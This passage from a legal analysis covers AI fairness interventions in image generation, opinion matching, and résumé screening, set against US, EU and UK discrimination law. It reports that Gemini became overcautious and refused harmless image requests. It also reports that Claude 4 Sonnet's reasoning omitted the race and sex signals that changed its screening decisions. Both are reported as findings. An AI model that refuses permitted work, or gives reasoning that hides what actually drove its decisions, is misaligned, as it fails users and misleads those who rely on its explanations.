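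OpenAI had filtered some images out of DALL·E 2's training data, which created or amplified demographic biases. For this separate problem, it set the more modest goal of keeping the filtered model from being more biased than an unfiltered one. It did not try to correct the biases in the original data.

In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini app from generating images of people, three weeks after launch. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explained that Google had tuned the app to show a range of people but hadn't accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as some historical scenes. The model had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests. Baum and Villasenor (2024) described a wider pattern in which attempts to reduce stereotypes either failed to produce varied subjects or added variety where it didn't belong. A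 group-level target doesn't specify which images should change, so the developer needs a separate rule to decide.

Discrimination law probably doesn't reach most of these pictures. Drawing a fictional surgeon doesn't cost anyone a job, and everyone who types the same request has the same odds of getting a particular result. The case against refusals is a little stronger, because a white user may feel worse served by an app that will draw a Black family but not a white one. But the app is reacting to the subject of the picture, and a Black user who typed the same words would get the same refusal. Users have a better complaint under deception law if the company misdescribed its method.

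Advertising is an exception. The Fair Housing Act forbids housing advertisements that indicate a racial preference, and in *Ragin v. New York Times* (1991) a federal appeals court let Black plaintiffs sue over years of housing advertisements whose models were almost all white. A landlord who fills a brochure with generated pictures of white tenants could face a similar claim. Steering the generator toward racial variety would lower that risk without denying any applicant a job, because generated pictures don't use human models.

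### Matching a population's opinions

Some researchers want a language model's answers to vary as people's opinions do. Sorensen and colleagues call a model distributionally pluralistic if, for each question and each possible answer:

P(model gives the answer) = P(member of the population gives the answer)

An outcome target might require a model to support a policy in about 60% of its replies if 60% of a country's adults support it. Any single user may then see only one side. Sorensen and colleagues contrast this target with two alternatives. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable views, and a reader can check whether it does so from a single reply. A steerable model takes whichever perspective the user requests.

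Sorensen and colleagues also found evidence that standard preference training may make a model's answers match a population less well. They suggested using distributional models to simulate survey responses, but noted drawbacks. Such models express common opinions often even when those opinions are harmful, many open-ended questions have no survey data, and nobody has settled whose opinions a general chatbot should match.

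Later work has made some progress on methods. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) trains models on measured human values, though it notes that few papers have tried to match a model's outputs to such data. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses preference training to teach a single small model to present several views at once.

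Training a model to match survey opinions doesn't by itself deny anyone anything. If a developer gives men's and women's answers equal weight, a man and a woman who ask the model the same question still have the same chance of getting each response. The legal risk grows if the developer tailors responses to the user's own traits. Suppose a lender's chatbot infers that a customer is a woman and answers with the financial preferences of an average woman, leading her to a worse loan. She would have a plausible claim under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, although that is an inference from the statute's general ban on credit discrimination. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broadly defined attributes can reduce people to stereotypes. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) identifies a related weakness in prompts that mention only a person's country, because they treat everyone there as alike.

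Distributional matching would be a bad way to choose employees. Suppose 30 of 100 managers would reject an applicant, ten of them because she is a woman. A model that matched the managers perfectly would reject her 30% of the time, and a third of those rejections would reproduce sex discrimination. Under *Teal*, matching the population would be no defense.

### Political even-handedness

Developers who train for political balance mostly compare pairs of answers. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, each pair asking for similar help from opposite political sides. A grader model checks whether the two answers are equally thorough and willing, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the tested model refuses. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%. Anthropic had also used reinforcement learning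 to reward answers that fit written character traits, including answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal.

OpenAI's test for political bias, published in October 2025, used about 500 questions with different political slants, covering 100 topics. It measured five kinds of bias, including stating political opinions as the model's own and covering only one side of an issue. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed 30% less bias than its earlier models.

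The target in both tests resembles a rule that similar requests deserve similar treatment, and neither test requires half of a model's opinions to be conservative. But the final score is an average, so a model could score 95% and still treat one topic very unevenly.

None of the main federal discrimination statutes protects political opinion as such. A private developer can therefore favor one political side without breaking them, but must still follow the rules on deception and government purchasing. Other laws can restrict political discrimination in hiring. The District of Columbia, for example, forbids employers to discriminate by political affiliation, and the Supreme Court held in *Rutan v. Republican Party of Illinois* (1990) that governments generally can't base ordinary hiring on party support. A résumé screener that lowers applicants' scores for campaign work could violate either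 rule, even if the underlying model writes politically balanced essays.

### Language models that screen applicants

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether language models treat the same résumé differently when the applicant's apparent race or sex changes. They changed the names on real IT résumés and asked each model whether to interview the applicant. They tried four instructions against bias, from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four smaller models with downloadable weights.

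The instructions kept the gaps close to zero in simple prompts. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture. With Meta's description, the gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points for Mistral Small, one of the downloadable models. The three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking those models to reason before answering removed the gaps, but they returned when the prompt limited the models to accepting the top 10% of candidates.

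The gaps reached 12 points and consistently favored Black over white candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page caused the gap, but it was about as large after they deleted that language.

The models' written reasoning didn't reveal the problem. In one experiment, changing the demographic signal changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés, but its reasoning never acknowledged race or sex as a factor. An employer that kept these explanations as proof of fair treatment would have a record of plausible reasons that omitted the influence of race or sex.

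The prompts generally lacked detailed job descriptions, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current products may not show gaps of the same size or direction. There is stronger evidence that passing a simple name-swap test doesn't guarantee similar results with an employer's actual prompt.

### Editing race and sex out of the calculations

Karvonen and Marks then tried changing the four downloadable models from the inside. As a model reads, it represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers. On average, the numbers for text about Black people differ from those for text about white people in a consistent direction. The researchers found this direction for race, and another for sex, using artificial examples labelled by trait. They then applied the following edit throughout the model while it read each résumé:

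new numbers = old numbers − (position along the trait's direction − midpoint) × direction

Suppose text about white applicants averages 4 along the race direction and text about Black applicants averages −2, so the midpoint is 1. Résumés at 3.5 and −1 both move to 1, and their other information stays the same.

The edit brought every gap below 2.5 points, and most below one point. It also worked when the researchers removed the names and signalled race through an alumni group at a historically Black college or a mostly white university. On a general knowledge test, two models lost less than half a point, while the two Gemma-3 models lost 1.1 and 3.7 points. In settings where the models had shown no bias, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points.

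This method uses the trait to find the direction but sets no target for group totals. The developer checks whether changing someone's apparent race or sex still changes the model's answer, which tests how the model treats each person.

### Who is liable when nobody wrote the rule?

An unedited screener could deny a white applicant an interview because of her race, and a name-swap test would be strong evidence that it had. But a disparate treatment claim also requires intent, and here the employer told the model to ignore race.

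The Supreme Court held in *Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls* (1991) that an explicit sex-based rule is disparate treatment even if the employer's motive is benign. The applicant could argue that a model that changes its answer when only the name changes is applying an explicit racial rule. The employer would reply that nobody adopted such a rule and that the model learned it from data without anyone's knowledge. That reply is reasonable from an employer that had no warning, but it would be much less convincing from one that ran the test, saw an 11-point gap and kept using the model. No court has ruled on either situation.

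Separately, an employer that copies the model's own reasoning into the explanation that Colorado's 2026 law will require may unknowingly give the applicant a false account. A vendor that advertises its anti-bias prompt as proof of equal treatment has a similar problem under deception law if its own tests show unequal treatment.

*Mobley v. Workday* is the main case so far on whether the vendor can also be liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and was rejected every time, once at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after applying. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let his disparate impact claims proceed in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), because Title VII and the age and disability statutes define "employer" to include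 an employer's agent, and Mobley had plausibly claimed that employers delegated rejecting applicants to Workday's tools.

Lin distinguished these tools from a spreadsheet. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and drops everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker has taken no part in the decision. She also imagined a vendor whose tool secretly screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. Employers using the tool don't know this, so they have no discriminatory intent. Unless the vendor counts as an agent, it seems nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

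The same reasoning could apply to a vendor that secretly trains its screener with a group penalty. The vendor knows why the model moves offers from group A to group B and the employer doesn't, so a rejected applicant in group A might have a disparate treatment claim against the vendor alone. This is an inference, because Lin dismissed Mobley's intent claims. She held that it wasn't enough for him to argue that Workday knew about its tools' effects. A training penalty would be far better evidence of intent than that knowledge. Mobley may ask to restore his claims if he finds evidence of intent.

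The legal position of a general-purpose chatbot's maker is less clear. If an employer pastes résumés into the chatbot and asks for a ranking, the model takes part in the decision in a way a spreadsheet doesn't. But the chatbot's maker never offered to screen applicants, and may not know that anyone is using it for that. A company that builds a screening product on the chatbot looks much more like Workday.

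### Where the Workday case stands

Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that on May 29, 2026, a magistrate judge let Workday withhold its bias-testing data because its lawyers had selected the data and the testing was done for legal advice. The judge did order Workday to produce records about its own workforce, because it uses the same tools to hire and the records might show what it knew about disparities. A vendor may therefore be able to keep a name-swap test confidential, in which case applicants would have to run their own.

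On June 22, Lin allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law to proceed. She held that an agent such as Workday can be directly liable under that law for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable.

The age claims have gone furthest. In May 2025 Lin provisionally let applicants join these claims as a group. At that stage, Mobley needed only substantial allegations that the applicants were in a similar position (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). In January 2026 Workday argued that the federal age statute doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have adopted this view. Lin rejected Workday's argument, and in July she refused to let the company appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

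On November 10, Workday asked the judge to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to reject nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability claims, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the filings, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says that employers make the decisions, and that for most of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. It adds that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't.

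If that comparison is accurate, it would seriously weaken the claim that the software caused the rejections. But the comparison relies on applicants' own declarations, and Lin has made no finding on it. She will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

Mobley graduated from Morehouse, one of the historically Black colleges in Karvonen and Marks's experiment. He alleges that software can infer race from such details, and the experiment supports him on that point. But the models in the experiment favored applicants with ties to those colleges, and the experiment didn't test Workday's products, so it can't show whether those products hurt him.

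### Is removing a trait's influence safer than equalizing totals?

The two aims can conflict. Suppose a language model selects 150 people in A and 50 in B for interviews, with no limit on the number of interviews, and that a name typical of B raises a résumé's chance of selection by five percentage points. In the table, removing this effect is assumed to move each group halfway.

| | Yes answers in A | Yes answers in B | Ratio | Does changing the name matter? |
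|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited screener | 150 (25%) | 50 (12.5%) | 0.50 | Yes, in favor of B |
| Trait's influence removed | 165 (27.5%) | 40 (10%) | 0.36 | Hardly |
| Trained toward equal totals | 120 (20%) | 80 (20%) | 1.00 | Probably more than before |

When two résumés differ only in the applicant's race, the unedited screener favors the applicant from group B, yet overall it selects applicants from group A at twice the rate of group B. A rejected applicant from group A may have lost her interview because of her race, but she would have trouble bringing a disparate impact claim because her group is selected more often.

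Removing a name's influence on the answer is easier to defend against a disparate treatment claim. The employer can say that it stopped the name from affecting the answer and had no number to reach. This fits Kim's distinction between repairing a model and balancing its results. Even the Justice Department's strict view of neutral rules applies only when their purpose is to change the racial balance, and here removing the influence moves the balance away from equality.

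A rejected applicant in B could still object that the employer studied race and then changed the model in a way that lost her group ten interviews. If the employer made the edit after scoring her, she could cite *Ricci*. The employer would answer that she had no right to an advantage based on her race. The employer's argument seems stronger, but it remains untested.

The first reason to look at totals is the 0.36. The edit doesn't correct biased performance ratings or irrelevant requirements that lower B's scores, so the employer could still face a disparate impact claim. An outsider can also calculate a selection rate without access to the model, whereas checking a trait's influence requires many controlled tests. But models with matching results may have used different methods. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) reports that, on one type of organizational decision, models were similarly accurate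 but differed widely in how closely they followed the target decision process.

Removal can also take out too much or too little. A direction that tracks race may also carry other information, such as experience gained in an alumni network, and some of that may be relevant to the job. Karvonen and Marks compared only Black candidates with white candidates and men with women, so their results don't show that the method works for age or disability. Ignoring a disability can also be a mistake, because the law sometimes requires an employer to make a reasonable accommodation. A remaining gap of 2.5 points would still change about 250 answers in every 10,000 matched pairs of résumés.

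An employer can respond to the totals without training toward them. It can first remove the name's influence, then investigate why the ratio is 0.36. If it finds an irrelevant factor, such as employment gaps, it can tell the screener to disregard that factor and test whether the instruction works with the prompt the employer actually uses.

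## How do European and British law treat the same interventions?

An employer in Paris or Berlin that wants to turn the 150–50 split into 120–80 faces two bans much like the American ones. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) explains that European Union law calls them direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favorably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected trait. It is lawful only under listed exceptions, such as for a job that genuinely requires a woman. Age is unusual because EU law lets employers justify some direct age discrimination.

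Indirect discrimination means using an apparently neutral practice that puts people who share a trait at a particular disadvantage. An employer can justify the practice by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. A statistical gap can shift the burden of proof to the employer, though it doesn't prove discrimination. The employer might then have to show that the model behind the 150–50 split predicts performance and that no equally good method available to it would have produced a smaller gap.

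EU law also allows positive action, meaning measures to help a disadvantaged or underrepresented group. The EU treaties let member states give "specific advantages" to the underrepresented sex but don't require them to, so what an employer may do depends on its country's law.

### When may sex break a tie?

The limits on positive action come mainly from four cases about women in public employment. In *Eckhard Kalanke v Freie Hansestadt Bremen* (1995), a man and a woman applied to manage a section of the parks department in Bremen, Germany, and a conciliation board judged them equally qualified. Bremen's law automatically gave the job to the woman because women made up less than half the staff at that level. The European Court of Justice ruled that this was sex discrimination, and that the exception for promoting equal opportunity didn't cover "absolute and unconditional priority" for women.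 The Court also objected that Bremen, by aiming for equal representation at every level, replaced equal opportunity with the result that equal opportunity is supposed to produce.

Two years later the Court accepted a softer rule in *Hellmut Marschall v Land Nordrhein-Westfalen* (1997). A German state gave women priority for promotion over equally qualified men, unless reasons specific to a particular man justified choosing him. France and the United Kingdom argued that this exception was vague and would rarely help anyone. The Court replied that equally qualified men and women don't have equal chances in practice, because employers often assume that women will interrupt their careers or work less flexible hours. It allowed the preference as long as every male candidate received an objective assessment that could override it, and the assessment criteria didn't discriminate against women.

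*Georg Badeck and Others* (2000) concerned a more ambitious law in the German state of Hesse, which set binding two-year targets for the share of women in appointments and promotions. The Court upheld the measures it was asked about:

- **Jobs.** A woman could win a tie if her appointment was needed to meet the target, but other claims could outweigh hers, such as those of disabled or long-term unemployed candidates.
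- **Temporary academic posts.** The target had to be at least the share of women among graduates, higher-degree holders or students in the subject, depending on the post. It could affect a decision only when candidates were equally qualified.
- **Training.** Women got at least half the places in occupations where they were underrepresented, provided enough women applied. Men could still train in the private sector.
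- **Interviews.** Employers had to interview all the qualified women, or at least as many women as men. An interview improves someone's chances without guaranteeing her a job.

An outcome target was therefore lawful in itself. What mattered was how an employer could meet it.

The Court was stricter that July in *Abrahamsson and Anderson* (2000). Sweden had created 30 professorships to increase the number of women professors. When filling them, universities had to prefer a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man unless the difference was so great that the appointment would no longer be objective. The University of Göteborg chose Elisabet Fogelqvist over Leif Anderson, although an appeals board found him clearly stronger in research. The Court ruled against the scheme even though it was limited to a fixed number of posts. Nobody could say precisely how large a difference the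 scheme tolerated, so sex ultimately decided the appointment.

The Court did accept a preference between candidates with "equivalent or substantially equivalent merits", if the employer assesses each candidate's individual circumstances. Under the four cases, an employer may use sex to break a tie or near-tie, but not automatically, and not in favor of someone clearly less qualified.

### Cutoffs and near-ties

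Suppose group A in the 1,000-applicant example is men and group B is women. Separate cutoffs of 73 for men and 64 for women are direct discrimination, and positive action is unlikely to excuse them. The 30 men who lose offers have a 70% chance of doing the job well, against 50% for the women who replace them, so it would be hard to call their merits substantially equivalent. Nobody assesses the candidates' individual circumstances either.

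A tie-break has a smaller effect. Suppose 12 men just above the common cutoff and 12 women just below it have scores too close for the model to rank reliably. Recruiters read all 24 files and find the candidates about equally good. If they choose all 12 women over the 12 men, the split becomes 138–62 and the selection ratio 0.67, still well below four-fifths. The actual change should be smaller, because the recruiters must be willing to choose a man whose circumstances give him a stronger claim.

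If the employer programs the model to pick the woman in every near-tie, the preference is automatic, as it was in *Kalanke*. Programming the model this way may also conflict with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which restricts important decisions made solely by automated means.

### Can accurate statistics justify using sex?

European insurers used to charge men and women different prices because their risks differed on average. An EU directive generally prohibited this but let member states keep allowing it if accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk, according to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' case summary, *CJEU*. In *Test-Achats*, the European Court of Justice (2011) declared that exception invalid from December 21, 2012.

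The Court objected that the exception had no time limit and so conflicted with the directive's goal of equal treatment. Its legal adviser, Advocate General Juliane Kokott, had gone further: Pinsent Masons' *Test-Achats* quotes her view that insurers were using sex as "a kind of substitute criterion for other distinguishing features". A note in the German Law Journal, *ECJ finally paves the way for unisex premiums and benefits in insurance*, gives the judgment a similarly broad reading, in which sex-based prices are direct discrimination that cannot be justified.

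If that reading applies to hiring, an employer couldn't defend a separate scoring formula for each sex by showing that it predicts performance better. Separate tracks of the kind Hellman defends in American law would then be hard to justify. But the insurance rule does allow some uses of data about sex. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011), using sex in the calculation must not produce differences in individuals' premiums and benefits. By analogy, comparing men's and women's results while testing a model is much safer legally than letting an applicant's sex change her score.

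### When does an algorithm discriminate directly?

A training penalty is harder to classify, because the finished model never receives anyone's sex. Many scholars treat bias in such models as indirect discrimination, which an employer can try to justify. But Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023) that some biased models discriminate directly under British and EU law.

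Under British law, using a criterion that is inseparable from a protected trait can be direct discrimination, even without a motive to discriminate. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people of pension age swim for free. Women reached pension age at 60 and men at 65, so a 61-year-old man had to pay while his wife, also 61, did not. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that this was direct discrimination, even though the council had only wanted to help pensioners. On this reasoning, a model that marks down graduates of women's colleges could discriminate directly, because everyone it penalizes for that reason is a woman.

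The argument can also apply to a model trained to help women. Some of the photograph models tested by Lohaus and colleagues could reconstruct sex almost perfectly. If a model does this and gives a bonus for being female, it looks much like the council's pension-age rule. The comparison is weaker for a loose proxy such as hair length. A rejected man could still argue that the developer chose the weights because fewer men would then succeed. The Court of Justice hasn't decided whether that would make a training penalty direct discrimination.

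The positive action cases are more helpful to a developer who repairs the model. Hesse told employers to ignore seniority unless it was relevant to the job, and not to penalize part-time work or leave taken to care for children. In *Abrahamsson*, the Court called such criteria legitimate even though they generally favor women and are meant to reduce inequality, provided they are transparent and open to review. An employer can therefore drop irrelevant employment gaps from its model even if its declared aim is to help women. This reasoning doesn't support adding weight to hair length, which has nothing to do with the work. A penalty that affects hundreds of features may also fail the transparency requirement.

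### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI by risk and classes most hiring models as high-risk. Providers, the Act's term for developers, must examine training data for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination, among other harms. Article 10(2)(g) requires "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate possible biases" that they find. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on. Grazioso and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't specify how to measure bias, so there is no set ratio that providers must reach.

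To look for racial bias, a developer usually needs data on race, which the GDPR puts in a specially protected category along with health data. Sex and age aren't in that category. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act, created a broader permission to use protected data to look for bias. It was published on July 24, 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), and came into force three days later.

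The permission is in the new Article 4a, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces. Providers of high-risk systems "may exceptionally process special categories of personal data" to the extent "strictly necessary to ensure bias detection and correction". They must meet six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, wouldn't do the job effectively.
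2. The provider limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms.
3. Only authorized people have access, under strict and documented controls.
4. No other party receives or accesses the data.
5. The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it needed this data and why other data wouldn't work.

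The previous version covered only providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a extends the permission to organizations that deploy those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. They must meet the same conditions, but this part of the article doesn't require them to look for bias. In January, the EU's data protection authorities asked lawmakers to keep the requirement that the use of such data be strictly necessary, National Law Review reported, and the final text does so.

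These conditions suit some methods better than others. A developer can use race to test a model or calculate a training penalty, then delete the data. An employer that sets separate cutoffs by race needs to know the race of every new applicant indefinitely, which looks like routine use rather than correction. The fourth condition could also be a problem for a vendor that needs its customers' records to test a model, because those customers would have to send it data on their applicants' race.

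Article 4a deals with access to data. It doesn't add an exception to the laws against direct discrimination, so a developer that lawfully holds data on race still can't use it to give one applicant a lower cutoff. Permission to correct bias also doesn't necessarily include permission to train with a group penalty, because a developer can correct bias in other ways, such as finding mislabeled records or removing an irrelevant factor.

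The duties for hiring models also start later than the permission. The new date is December 2, 2027, according to Grazioso and colleagues. Until then, a developer has a legal way to use the data needed to test for racial bias, but the Act doesn't require the test.

### Britain's Equality Act

Britain has left the EU, but its Equality Act 2010 keeps the same division between direct and indirect discrimination. Two sections allow positive action. According to Irwin Mitchell's *Positive action v positive discrimination*, section 158 covers positive action in general and section 159 covers recruitment and promotion.

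Under section 158, an employer may take proportionate steps to help a group that it reasonably thinks is disadvantaged, has different needs or participates at a disproportionately low rate. The official code of practice mentions outreach, mentoring, reserved places on training courses and "setting targets for increasing participation". An employer could use this section to attract more applicants from group B, but not to prefer them when making offers.

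Section 159 lets an employer prefer a candidate because of a protected trait if it reasonably thinks that people with the trait are disadvantaged or underrepresented. Three further conditions apply:

- The preferred candidate is "as qualified as" the other.
- The employer has no policy of treating people with the trait more favorably in recruitment or promotion.
- The preference is a proportionate way to reduce the disadvantage or increase participation.

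An employer doesn't need section 159 if the training penalty treats no one more favorably because of race or sex. If the penalty does favor some people on those grounds, the section probably won't help, because the penalty changes everyone's score whether or not the candidates are equally qualified.

### When Cheshire Police treated 127 people as equal

The first tribunal decision on section 159 was *Mr M Furlong v The Chief Constable of Cheshire Police*, issued by the Employment Tribunals in February 2019. The police force in Cheshire, in northwest England, wanted more diverse officers. In 2017, only 1.3% of its officers were from ethnic minorities, and 31% were women. That year, 675 people applied to join, and 127 passed the final interview for 85 places.

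The force declared all 127 candidates equal. It first chose women and candidates who were from an ethnic minority, gay, lesbian, bisexual, transgender or disabled. It then chose people who already worked for the force, and filled the remaining places according to candidates' scores at an earlier assessment center. Furlong, a white heterosexual man without a disability, had passed but didn't get a place.

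The tribunal accepted that the force reasonably thought these groups were underrepresented and that its aim was legitimate. It still found direct discrimination because the force failed all three further conditions. Interviewers' notes showed large differences among the people who passed. One scored 27 out of 33, while another was a "weak pass" whom the interviewer didn't support hiring. The force also ranked the last group by score, which undermined its claim that everyone who passed was equal. Its fixed order of selection also amounted to a policy.

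The tribunal also thought the preference was disproportionate, partly because outreach and other measures were already working and the force hadn't assessed their effects. The figures offer some support for this view. Before the force applied any preference, about 22% of female applicants had passed the final interview, compared with 17% of male applicants. The tribunal concluded that Furlong would have been hired without the preference.

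The decision doesn't bind other tribunals, but a later case also went against the employer. In *Turner-Robson and others v The Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024), a minority ethnic sergeant received a detective inspector's post without competition. Baker McKenzie's *Promotion of minority ethnic employee without any competitive process was unlawful* reports that three white officers won their case because they had no chance to apply. An employer that never compares the candidates would struggle to show that they are equally qualified.

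### How wide can a score band be?

*Furlong* doesn't require identical scores. Police guidance quoted in the judgment cites an EU Advocate General's view that absolute equality between two candidates is a fiction. But government guidance says two candidates generally aren't equal just because both passed, for example if one scored 71% and the other 91% when the pass mark was 70%.

Between those extremes, an employer might use the test's margin of error. A common formula for the largest gap that could plausibly be noise is:

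band width = 1.96 × √2 × standard deviation of scores × √(1 − reliability)

Reliability measures how consistently the test scores the same people, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%. With a standard deviation of 10 points and a reliability of 0.9, the band is 8.8 points wide, so scores of 65 and 73 would count as tied. This comes close to allowing the separate cutoffs of 64 and 73.

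*Furlong* suggests that a tribunal wouldn't accept this calculation alone. The Cheshire force had detailed interview notes and ignored them. Even when scores can't separate two candidates, an employer may be able to distinguish them using work samples or references. People near the top of a wide band will do better on average than those near the bottom, even if the scores can't reliably rank any given pair. A narrow band followed by a real comparison of the candidates is much easier to defend. If the employer then fills its remaining places by exact score, it repeats Cheshire's mistake.

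### Three contrasts with American law

Separate cutoffs fare badly in both systems. The differences are clearer elsewhere.

An American employer that considers race or sex under *Weber* and *Johnson* needs an affirmative action plan. A British employer using section 159 must not have a policy of favoring the group it wants to help, although it may have a policy of considering a tie-break. If a multinational company programmed the same preference into its hiring software everywhere, it might cite its written plan as a defense in the United States, while a rejected applicant in Britain could use the plan as evidence against it.

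American disparate treatment law requires intent, which an employer may lack if nobody told its language model to consider race. Under *James*, a British employer can commit direct discrimination without intending to. In Britain, an applicant who shows that changing only the name on an application changes the result would have a strong case, even if the employer had instructed the model to ignore race.

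The European Court of Justice has approved neutral, job-related criteria meant to help women, whereas the US Justice Department objects to neutral changes meant to alter the racial balance. An employer in Paris that stops penalizing career breaks can say openly that it wants to hire more women, while an American employer making the same change would be safer giving only the job-related reason.
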